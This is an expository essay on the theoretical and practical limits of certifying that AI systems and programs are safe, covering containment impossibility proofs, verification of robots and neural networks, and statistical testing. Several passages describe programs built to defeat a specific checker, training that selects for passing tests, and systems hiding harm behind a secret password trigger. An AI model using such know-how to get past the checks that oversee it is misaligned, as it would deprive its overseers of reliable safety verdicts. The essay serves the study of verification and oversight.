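Step 1 does no harm, because the simulated Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. The program reaches step 2 only if T stops. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T stops on I. This means an algorithm that computed Harm for every program and input would solve the halting problem. No such algorithm exists, so no algorithm can block exactly the harmful runs.

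The proof lets T use any amount of time and memory, and it treats harm as a defined event that the machine's language can trigger. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds, by assuming that such a machine can simulate a universal Turing machine and that its data can include any input to one. They assume this because the machine's program and its data about the world could be arbitrarily complex. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

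That conclusion doesn't follow for any particular machine. Suppose a computer runs whatever program its user types, and its language includes the instruction HarmHumans, but the computer always skips that instruction. It can simulate every Turing machine, yet the correct value of Harm is "no" for every input. Reaching the conclusion requires assuming that for every T and I, some state of the world makes the machine run T on I and do harm only if T stops. HaltHarm meets this condition, but the argument doesn't show that a superintelligent machine would.

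The definition of containment also requires control to allow every harmless run, so a machine that its owners keep switched off does not count as contained, even though it harms nobody. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss complete isolation and object that it gives up the machine's benefits. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that containment is impossible. They also write that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate. That claim is too strong, because a checker that may answer "don't know" can avoid errors altogether.

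Some researchers also infer from Rice's theorem that people might not be able to tell when superintelligent machines have arrived. The theorem rules out an algorithm that recognises superintelligence in every possible program, but it doesn't prevent people from recognising it in a machine that keeps outperforming them.

Their comparison with "busy beavers" shows that a problem no algorithm can solve in general may still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes as many symbols before stopping as any machine with the same number of states can. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best five-state machine then known, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was.

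### Robots that never stop

HaltHarm takes one input, works on it and may finish. A robot keeps taking in new information through repeated rounds of sensing, planning and acting, each of which takes a finite time. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) points out that Rice's theorem does not directly cover such programs, because it concerns what a program computes from a given input. The paper therefore proves a separate theorem for them.

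In the model, an observer has the robot's program and can watch the robot for any finite period. The observer wants to know whether the robot will always obey some rule of law or ethics. The rule must be non-trivial, which roughly means that some robot always obeys it, but replacing that robot's actions partway through a run, without changing what it senses, would sometimes make it break the rule.

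Stopping at red lights is a rule of this kind. Take a delivery robot that always stops at them, and add the following to its program:

1. At the end of each round, carry out the next 100 steps of some Turing machine's computation and save the result.
2. If the computation ends, switch to a set of actions that ignores red lights.

Every round still ends in a finite time. The robot obeys the rule forever if and only if the computation never ends, so an algorithm that could determine whether any given robot will always obey would solve the halting problem. Watching the robot doesn't help much, because one that has stopped at a million red lights may still break the rule in the next round.

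The theorem applies only to robots with unlimited memory, since the saved computation may keep growing. Another theorem by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, about the instructions that robots send each other, also covers robots with limited memory, but it rules out only checkers that would be feasible to use.

Neither theorem depends on which ethical rule is right. Each observer decides what counts as ethical, and two observers might disagree about, for example, whether a robot should advise another to turn left or right when either choice will hurt someone. The limit applies to both observers as long as each approves of some actions and not others. But because the proof covers so many rules, it reveals little about any actual robot. It relies on robots that contain a hidden switch, and an engineer who has written a simple program without one may be able to prove that the robot always stops at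 red lights.

### What finite evidence can confirm

Some undecidable properties of programs, such as halting, can still be confirmed when they hold. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out which answers about an AI system's programs anyone can confirm.

He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. A rulebook can cover exactly the programs in a class if and only if the class is confirmable. Given such a rulebook, the gatekeeper can confirm that a program belongs to the class by trying possible certificates in turn until one passes. Conversely, given a procedure that confirms membership, the number of steps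 it takes can serve as the certificate.

Pérez-Acle applies this to three rules:

| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |

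Confirming a violation of the safety rule is easy, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the safe opens. Confirming compliance is impossible in general, as HaltHarm illustrates. A program that runs T and then opens the safe complies only if T never stops, and no method can confirm that for every such T.

Some leaks are easy to confirm too. If the two reports contain different words in the same place, they will always differ. But a program can also leak by publishing nothing. Suppose it publishes "0" if it receives the first memo, but if it receives the second, it runs T and publishes "0" only if T stops. If T never stops, the second report stays empty, which reveals which memo the program had. The gatekeeper can never confirm this leak, because an empty report looks the same as a late one. Compliance is no easier to confirm, because another program might publish the memo itself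 once T stops.

For similar reasons, running a program cannot always confirm that it follows the response rule, or that it breaks it. A program that answers requests only after T stops breaks the rule if T never stops. A program that answers request number n unless T stops within n steps complies if and only if T never stops, and no number of answered requests can establish that.

The result for confidentiality depends heavily on what counts as a leak. Pérez-Acle's observer sees what a report contains and in what order, but not when each item appears. If a difference in timing also counted as a leak, confidentiality would behave like safety. The gatekeeper could run the program on both memos side by side and catch any leak at the first step where the reports differed.

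Under his definitions, confidentiality and response are harder to judge than safety. With an oracle for the halting problem, the gatekeeper could judge every program for safety by finding out whether a search for the forbidden operation ever stops. Confidentiality and response require a stronger oracle, one that decides whether programs with access to the first oracle halt.

A general theorem explains the pattern. Suppose that a rule depends only on a program's visible behaviour, and let C be either the class of programs that obey it or the class of those that break it. Then C is confirmable if and only if some program can list a set B of finite records of behaviour such that

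$$C = \{\, p : p \text{ extends some record in } B \,\}$$

A program extends a record if it does everything in the record, in the same order, and possibly more afterwards. Programs that open the safe form a confirmable class, because a record that includes the opening settles the matter whatever happens next. A class can fail the test in two ways:

- Doing more can take a program out of the class. A program that has done nothing so far belongs with the safe ones only if it never goes on to open the safe.
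- No finite record is enough to put a program in the class. A record can show answers to a million requests but not to every request.

When a rule permits some programs and forbids others based on their behavior, no method can confirm every member of both groups. A program that never does anything visible must belong to one group, and a program that has been silent so far could still do something that puts it in the other.

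Pérez-Acle suggests writing rules that a finite record can settle, such as "publish a signed statement before acting". The gatekeeper can confirm compliance by running the program until the statement appears, but the program may then open the safe. Such a rule can be confirmed because nothing the program does later can break it, so it is a poor substitute for a guarantee about the program's later behavior.

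### Programs that wait for a counterexample

Pérez-Acle also gives an example of a short, readable program that nobody can currently judge. It tries to write each even number in turn, starting from 4, as the sum of two primes. If it ever finds one that can't be written this way, it opens the safe.

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as in 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. The safe will therefore stay shut forever if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. In Pérez-Acle's longest test, the program examined every even number up to 2,000,004 and the safe stayed shut. The same kind of test took 1,001 steps to catch a program that opens the safe if it finds a square of at least one million.

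He writes that no rulebook can certify the Goldbach program unless somebody proves the conjecture. A rulebook could, however, list the program as permitted, and that entry would be correct if the conjecture is true. But nobody can establish that the rulebook is reliable without a proof.

Until November 2026, a program that searched for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis was in the same position. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias published a proof that it is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the divisors of n, and let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if

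$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n \quad \text{for every } n \ge 1$$

The two sides can be close. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. Suppose a program checks n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, calculating the right-hand side as accurately as necessary, and opens the safe if the inequality ever fails. The program will never open the safe if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

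On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had found the proof with the AI model Claude and written it in Lean, a language for mathematics that computers can check. It is 17 million lines long. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Dozens of people had compiled the proof, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

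The Riemann program will therefore never open the safe. This was already true before 20 November, but Alpöge's proof and Lagarias's now together certify it. They settle the question for this program and any others whose safety follows from the hypothesis. The general problem is still undecidable.

Goldbach's conjecture remains unproved, according to *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), posted on 4 December, which uses it to show how a valid certificate can mislead. Karazoupis wrote a statement in Lean that resembles the conjecture but uses a form of subtraction that stops at zero. Under this subtraction, 3 + 3 − 20 equals 0, so the primes 3 and 3 count as summing to 20, and likewise to every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof correctly passed all six checks because the statement it proves is true, but that statement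 is not Goldbach's conjecture.

This is why the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis separately from its proof. A machine's certificate needs its statement checked separately too, because it may correctly establish that the machine never performs the operation formally defined as "harm" while the definition leaves out much of what people mean by the word.

### Safe programs that every rulebook leaves out

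The Goldbach program is hard to certify because of an open problem in mathematics. Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook will never cover, however much mathematics its author knew. The rulebook only has to be sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe program as safe. The program, q, has access to its own text and works as follows:

1. Try every possible certificate in turn, looking for one that the rulebook accepts as evidence that q is safe.
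2. If such a certificate turns up, open the safe.

If the rulebook accepted a certificate for q, q would find it and open the safe, and the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore accepts no certificate for q. The search never ends and the safe stays shut, so q is a harmless program that the rulebook cannot certify. It is a contrapredictive device that reacts to the rulebook's verdict.

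This also gives a limit on its length. The text of q consists of the program that checks certificates, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. If the checking program has n bits, then

$$\text{length of } q = n + c$$

where c does not depend on the rulebook. In other words, a sound rulebook of n bits always leaves out a safe program of about n bits. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. The extra code came to 938 to 949 characters, so "about n bits" is a good description only for rulebooks much longer than these. No checker certified its q, and none of the four programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

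Adding q to the rulebook as a special case doesn't complete it, because the larger rulebook has a q of its own. Every sound rulebook leaves out infinitely many safe programs. But this is a worst-case result, and the gatekeeper loses almost nothing by refusing q, since q only ever searches. The theorem does not show how many useful programs a good rulebook would have to refuse.

Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can follow this argument and conclude that q is safe, although the rulebook itself contains no certificate for it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, make this gap the basis of a theorem about AI systems. They define three properties:

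- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. They prove it for several tasks, including judging whether a program is harmless. They define a harmless program as one that never enters certain harmful states specified in advance. For this task, they assume that the system doing the judging always finishes and doesn't enter a harmful state itself while working.

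For example, a program can run the system on the program's own text, enter a harmful state if the answer is "harmless", and stop otherwise. Both "harmless" and "harmful" would be wrong, so an accurate system has to answer "don't know". The program then stops without doing harm, so people who trust the system can correctly conclude that the program is harmless.

The limit also applies to systems that give probabilities instead of definite verdicts. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and either gives the probabilities that a program will halt or not halt, accurate to within 0.25, or gives no answer. For every such system, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but about which the system never gives an answer.

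The theorem depends heavily on its definitions of trust and proof. The human's solution assumes that the system is accurate. If it were inaccurate, people who trusted it could use the same argument to "prove" that a harmful program was harmless. The system can't give the one-word verdict that triggers the harm, but it might be able to print "If I am accurate, this program is harmless", which is all the argument establishes without that assumption.

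A human inspector would be equally unable to judge correctly a program that did harm if and only if that inspector declared it harmless. Another AI system that trusted the first could certify the original program as easily as a person could. So the theorem does not show that humans reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that it does. Like Wolpert's theorem about a single device, it concerns a question that one system cannot answer correctly but others may be able to.

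### Machines that rewrite themselves

If a machine can change its own code, a certificate for its current program may not apply to later versions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) represents such changes by an update rule, an algorithm that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. The paper defines safety as a property of what a program computes, so two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs are either both safe or both unsafe.

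Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem on self-modification is that no algorithm can identify all stable programs. A program is stable if it and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. He assumes that what the next version computes depends only on what the present version computes, not on how its code is written, so stability is a property of what programs compute. His other assumptions guarantee that some programs are stable and some are not, and the result then follows from Rice's theorem.

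One of these assumptions, that a program that never produces any output is unsafe, is odd. Under a rule such as "never open the safe", that program would be the clearest example of a safe one. His definition suits rules like "always answer eventually" better than it suits prohibitions. The proof doesn't need this assumption, though. Rice's theorem requires only that some programs be stable and others not, so the result also holds for prohibitions that meet this condition.

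The conclusions he draws from the theorem are a more serious problem. He infers that no algorithm can determine whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update. But the theorem covers all programs, including those not known to be safe or unsafe. In his example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update keeps its answer to input 0 and removes all the others. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so if a program is known to be safe, it is easy to determine that the next version won't be. Stability is undecidable in this example only because no algorithm can always tell whether the present version is safe.

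Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes and is therefore no longer general. A counterexample is a program that answers 1 to every input, with an update rule that adds 1 to every answer. The program never stops changing, and every version answers every input. The rule can meet all of his conditions if it also silences any program that answers 0 to input 0. This program never gives that answer, so it is never silenced.

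A weaker claim is correct, which is that some update rules make it undecidable whether the next version of a program will be safe, even when the current version is known to be. For example, an update might treat the old version's answer to input 0 as the number of a Turing machine. The new version gives the same answer to input n as the old one, unless that Turing machine stops within n steps, in which case the new version gives no answer. If the old version answered every input, the new one will do so if and only if the Turing machine never stops. So no method can predict the effect of every possible update. This doesn't settle what people can guarantee if they choose which updates to allow.

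Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI system could not solve the problem by supervising the first. He thinks the supervisor would have to be general to audit a general system, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This may be true of a supervisor that has to judge every possible system unaided, but checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. The programs that checked Alpöge's 17 million lines are far simpler than the AI model that helped write them, and could not have found the proof. A supervisor could similarly accept only updates that come with a proof of safety. It would have to refuse some safe updates, just as every sound rulebook leaves out some safe programs.

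## What changes when machines are finite, time-limited or built to be checked

Most theorems about certifying that a machine will do no harm assume programs with unlimited time and memory. Real machines have neither, so, as critics often point out, every question about a finite machine is decidable, meaning that some method always gives an answer. But that method may take far longer than anyone can wait.

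### Why a finite machine must repeat itself

A machine with m bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program, has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it is deterministic and receives nothing from outside, its present state determines its next one. Within 2ᵐ steps it must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats the same loop forever.

A checker can therefore run the machine for 2ᵐ steps. If the machine has not opened the safe by then, it never will. A machine that receives input or random numbers can take many paths, but they all stay within the same 2ᵐ states, so a checker can examine every state the machine could reach.

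A deterministic machine with 10 bits of memory and no outside input must halt or repeat a state within 1,024 steps. With 200 bits, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, and Lloyd's imaginary one-kilogram computer would need 94 years to run through them at one operation per step. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so its number of possible states has about 41 billion digits.

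These are maximums, and some questions need far less work. For example, a version of the Goldbach program that stores each number in 64 bits and stops at the largest only has to reach about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Mathematicians have already checked more than a fifth of that range.

### A time limit makes checking possible but not fast

Pérez-Acle answers the finite-machine objection with a theorem about time limits. Let the rule be that a program must not open the safe within T steps. Running the program for T steps shows whether it obeys the rule. A checker that read the code and answered much sooner would be more useful, but no such checker can be right about every program. Suppose that one such checker, D, is always right. As in Lloyd's theorem about deadlines, the proof uses a contrapredictive program, d, which runs D on d's own text and opens the safe only if D's verdict is "permitted".

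If D finishes early enough for d to act within T steps, D's verdict is wrong. D can be right only if it takes so long that d runs out of time. Let t be the number of steps D takes to judge d, c the number of steps d needs to imitate each of them, and c₀ the few steps d needs to read the verdict and act. Leaving out a small term for the length of d's text,

$$c\,t + c_0 \ge T$$

If T is a million and c is 2, D must spend about half a million steps on d. A checker that runs d for all T steps avoids the trap, because d is still simulating the checker when time runs out. The safe is therefore shut, and "permitted" is the correct answer.

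Pérez-Acle wrote a program of this kind against each of eight checkers, for time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

A checker that must always be right therefore has little advantage over a sandbox, a closed environment that runs the program and blocks the forbidden operation if the program reaches it. Faster checkers must sometimes make mistakes or answer "don't know".

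For a machine with m bits, a time limit of 2ᵐ steps covers its whole future. By the same argument, an always-correct checker D needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some m-bit programs. It also needs roughly m bits of memory, because if it used much less, then d, which has to run D, would fit into m bits and D would misjudge it. Pérez-Acle summarises this as a checker needing more memory than the programs it judges, but his proof gives slightly less, m bits minus an allowance that depends on the length of the checker's program. About 2m bits are enough, m to copy the program's state and m to count the steps, so memory is a fairly mild requirement and time is the main obstacle.

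### How often random programs defeat a short test

Program d exists only to defeat one checker. To see how other programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The instructions were simple, such as adding 1 to a number, jumping to another line, publishing a value or opening the safe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if the safe was still shut. He counted errors only for programs whose true category he could establish, for example because they stopped or repeated a state.

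Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The test wrongly passed some of these:

| Steps tested | Unsafe programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | none of those with 4 instructions, rising to 30.2% of those with 24 |
| 16 | up to 2.9%, for the longest programs |
| 32 | up to 0.2%, for the longest programs |
| 64 | two programs in all |
| 128 or more | none |

Even the worst figure, 30.2%, is only about half a percent of all programs of that length. Most unsafe programs opened the safe almost at once, with a median of step 6 or earlier at every length. But the errors of a short test grew with program length, and for any given test, anyone can write a program that opens the safe only after the test ends.

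Longer tests did not help in the same way with confidentiality, the rule about the two secret memos. Tests of 64 steps or more still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps. In every case the program published the same endless report for both memos but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one report was longer than the other.

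He concludes that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. This fairly describes his sample, but he warns that other kinds of program would give other error rates. Trained AI systems differ from both of his groups. Training selects them for high scores, so they are not random draws, and they can respond to rare inputs in ways that no short random program does. Ordinary training also has no particular tendency to produce a network that contains a copy of a checker and reverses its verdict.

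Training can still push a system towards the adversarial kind. If developers keep adjusting a network until it passes a test, they select for passing, and a network whose faults the test misses will do as well as one without faults. A coding agent that had a checker's source code could also write d. And people can hide faults in neural networks on purpose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems with planted violations that standard search methods have trouble finding. So the low error rates for random programs are most relevant when nothing in a system's development has selected for getting past the checker.

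### Building systems from parts that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can check every AI program, and suggest building systems that do not need such an algorithm. Developers would start with a finite set of components that provably have some property, and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics restates established theorems.

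The method works well for halting. One layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so any finite stack of layers also stops. Harmlessness is much harder to preserve. A component that reads medical records and a component that sends emails may each be harmless, but together they can leak the records.

To deal with harm, Melo and colleagues assume a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ of them and apply the judge function to each output. They call this problem decidable but intractable. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits.

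A filter takes much less work. It applies the judge function to each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable outputs from any model that always stops, without anyone having to understand the model. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge function, which has to capture human values and preferences. Melo and colleagues leave the function undefined and regard defining it as the main practical difficulty. If the function judges outputs one at a time, it may also miss harm that arises from a series of individually acceptable outputs.

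Agents bring back the problem of halting. Developers cap the length of each reply from a language model, so every reply ends, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may go on for ever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest making continued operation costly, with a utility such as

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - \alpha e^{\beta t}$$

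where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the running time, and α and β set the size and growth of the penalty. If no reward exceeds 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per minute, the penalty outweighs every reward after 46 minutes. The counter is much the safer choice. A penalty stops a system only if the system really pursues that utility, and whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers specified is part of what they need to check.

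A program that always halts can still be impractical or even impossible to check. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that takes a number n and outputs 1 if a given Turing machine stops within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Every run ends, but no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it always outputs 0, because n can be any whole number. Melo and colleagues therefore need their limit on input length as well as their guarantee of halting. Even then, the number of possibilities must be small enough to check. They propose designing systems with about 2⁸⁰ possibilities instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A computer that made a billion billion checks a second would take two weeks to get through 2⁸⁰.

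Gumbau Mezquita objects that their restriction only helps with one fixed finite system at a time. No algorithm can determine, for every safety rule, whether it holds on all finite machines, whatever their size, and a system that modifies itself might become any of them. This objection applies only if the system's memory can grow without limit. The program of a machine with m bits of memory is part of its state, so checking all 2ᵐ states also covers every version the machine could turn itself into. His more serious objection is that even for one finite system, some rules are so complex that probably no fast method can check them.

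### Lists that leave out some safe programs

A gatekeeper who approves programs does not need a correct verdict on all of them. Let P be the programs that the rules permit, and O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, such as those a business depends on. The gatekeeper needs a list A with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

so that A includes everything in O and nothing forbidden. It does not matter which other safe programs are on the list. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper who always reaches a decision can meet both requirements exactly when some algorithm decides membership of such a list. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting for ever, it is enough that the list is confirmable.

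Engineers already use such lists. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core, but first runs a verifier that admits only those it can prove safe. Another scheme, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with a proof of safety, so the computer only has to check the proof.

However, these methods reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this for very small machines, using a simple rule that admits only machines containing no forbidden operation. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

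Such lists make the theorems about unbounded machines less discouraging. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge argued in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the impossibility proof by Alfonseca and colleagues does not rule out practical work on safety. The harder question is whether the AI systems people want to use are simple enough to be on any list a computer can check.

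### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Neural networks are promising candidates for verification because they follow a precise sequence of instructions, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. Verifying a network means proving that every input in some region gives an output with a certain property. Researchers most often study local robustness. For example, if a network labels a picture "cat", it should give the same label to every picture whose pixels differ only slightly from the original's.

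In many networks, each artificial neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Three hundred neurons therefore have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these two behaviours. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states that verifying such networks is NP-complete. A verifier that always reaches an answer may therefore need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

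Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating limits on what each part of the network can output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example in which x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z = y_1 + y_2$$

The simplest method finds that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, and concludes that z lies between −4 and 4. But z equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. If the task is to prove that z stays below 3, the simplest method returns "unknown", but a method that tracks how y₁ and y₂ depend on the inputs can prove it. When the limits are still too loose, a complete verifier divides the region into smaller ones and tries again.

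An annual competition shows what researchers are trying to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools, and Ladner and colleagues list 553 networks and 3,618 problems, including these:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
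| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone is stable within a given region |
| Classifier for sentences | about 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence stay in the right class |
| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | about 13,000 | The advice obeys ten rules |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
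| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change slightly |

For each problem, a tool may find a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for one problem about the larger 100-category network, which has about 3.8 million parameters. Such a proof covers only one picture and its close variants. Memory is also a constraint, because standard verifiers must fit their calculations onto a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided each network's parameters between two processors, which cut peak memory use by 34% to 39% for some networks without changing the results.

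None of this comes close to proving that a large language model is harmless. Language models are transformers with billions of parameters, while the transformers in the competition have at most three layers and label only about 60% of pictures correctly. Researchers made them this small because larger ones are hard to verify. For the sentence classifier, a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof does not cover that model. Most importantly, nobody has a formula that defines "harmless" for conversation the way existing formulas define stability for a drone.

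The proofs also depend on the verifiers, which are programs and may have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so results very close to a limit may not hold for the network as it runs. Progress may speed up now that AI can write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent to build the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, which took them two months.

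Developers can make verification easier from the start. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained by methods designed to make later proofs easier. They also include networks that a program has rewritten to be harder to verify while computing exactly the same outputs. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on how a network is built as well as on what it does, which supports Melo and colleagues' advice to design for checking.

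### Statistical guarantees

Where proof is out of reach, testers can put a limit on how often a system fails. Suppose it fails on a proportion p of cases, and they test it on N cases drawn independently at random. The probability of seeing no failure at all is

$$(1-p)^N$$

With p = 0.001 and N = 3,000, this probability is about 5%. Testers who see no failure in 3,000 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand cases. In general, after N tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is about 3/N. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million tests without a failure, and a limit of one in a billion requires about 3 billion.

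In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that learning about one-in-a-million disasters would require an impossibly large amount of real-world data. That may be true if the data must come from real accidents. But if the software can run in a simulation, a thousand computers each running one test a second would complete 3 billion tests in 35 days, though the results would be only as good as the simulation. Yao also argues that verification remains intractable in general even if some error is acceptable, but counts a system as safe only if it avoids catastrophe on every possible input. A statistical limit is much easier to establish because it does not require the system to avoid catastrophe on every input.

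Random numbers help here only because the tests are a random sample of cases. They don't help a checker that must judge every program. Pérez-Acle shows that if a checker tosses coins and is right about each program with probability at least two thirds, an ordinary algorithm can give the right verdict every time. No algorithm can do that for the unbounded safety rule, so no such checker exists for it.

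The limit also holds only if the cases in use resemble the cases in the test. If no test patient had taken a new drug, the hospital could infer little from the limit about patients who take it. The limit does not protect against people who choose their inputs, either. Suppose a system does harm only when it receives one password of 128 random bits. Billions of random tests will almost certainly miss the password, and testers will correctly conclude that random inputs rarely cause harm, but anyone who knows the password can cause the harm at will.

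## What the limits imply for weapons, responsibility and fears of dangerous machines

Writers have drawn opposite practical lessons from the limits on predicting and certifying machines. Some conclude that nobody can rely on an armed robot to act rightly, or that nobody will be to blame when a learning machine does harm. Others conclude that dangerous machines are impossible, or that nobody should build advanced machines because nobody can guarantee they are safe.

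### Whether a machine can always tell which act is right

Some supporters of autonomous weapons want to program the Geneva Conventions into them, and expect the result to behave better than human soldiers. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, test that promise with four versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley:

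- **Two evils.** The trolley is heading for a group of children. You can switch it to another track, where it will severely injure some workmen. Neither choice is simply right.
- **An open future.** The trolley is heading for an empty track, but a notorious villain stands at the switch, ready to send it towards the workmen. You can stop her only by shooting her. In fact she is about to change her mind, so the shot would injure her for nothing.
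- **A missing fact.** This time she does pull the lever, but rust has jammed the switch. You don't know that, and again the shot would do needless harm.
- **A program to check.** The same woman, who says she has reformed, has written software for a new automatic switch. She hands over the complete source code. A robot must keep her in custody if the software would ever send a train towards the workmen. Otherwise it must eventually release her and let her install it.

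In the last case one choice is clearly better, the robot has all the relevant information, nothing happens by chance, and there is no deadline. Englert and colleagues show that the robot will still sometimes fail. Their argument runs:

1. A machine that always acts rightly must recognise the better act whenever there is one.
2. In some situations, the better act depends on whether a given program would ever carry out a given instruction.
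3. No algorithm answers that question correctly for every program.
4. A machine chooses its acts by an algorithm.
5. Therefore, no machine always acts rightly.

The result holds even if the engineer truthfully promises that her software responds to any signal of n bits within cn + c steps, for some fixed number c. Suppose the software simulates a Turing machine for n steps whenever it receives a signal of n bits. If the Turing machine stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workmen, and otherwise onto the empty track. The software always responds promptly, but like HaltHarm it is dangerous if and only if the Turing machine ever stops.

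It is easier for the robot to avoid releasing a guilty engineer than to avoid holding an innocent one for ever. If it tries one signal after another and holds the engineer until it has ruled out every fault, it will never release a guilty one. But if her software is safe, the search may never end, and any robot that never releases a guilty engineer will hold some innocent engineer for ever.

Englert and colleagues also give a military version, in which terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving cars and whole convoys are crashing. An army drone lands on a suspicious vehicle, reads its program, and must use deadly force if and only if the program is malicious. A drone that fired only after finding a fault would never attack a harmless convoy, but it might find the fault too late.

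The best reply is that real machines are finite. A railway switch with a fixed memory and a limit on the length of its signals has finitely many states, so some method can check it completely, though perhaps not in any reasonable time. Englert and colleagues themselves warn that the hard cases may be rare and contrived. They add that even defining how common such cases are is difficult, because the proportion depends on how one writes programs down.

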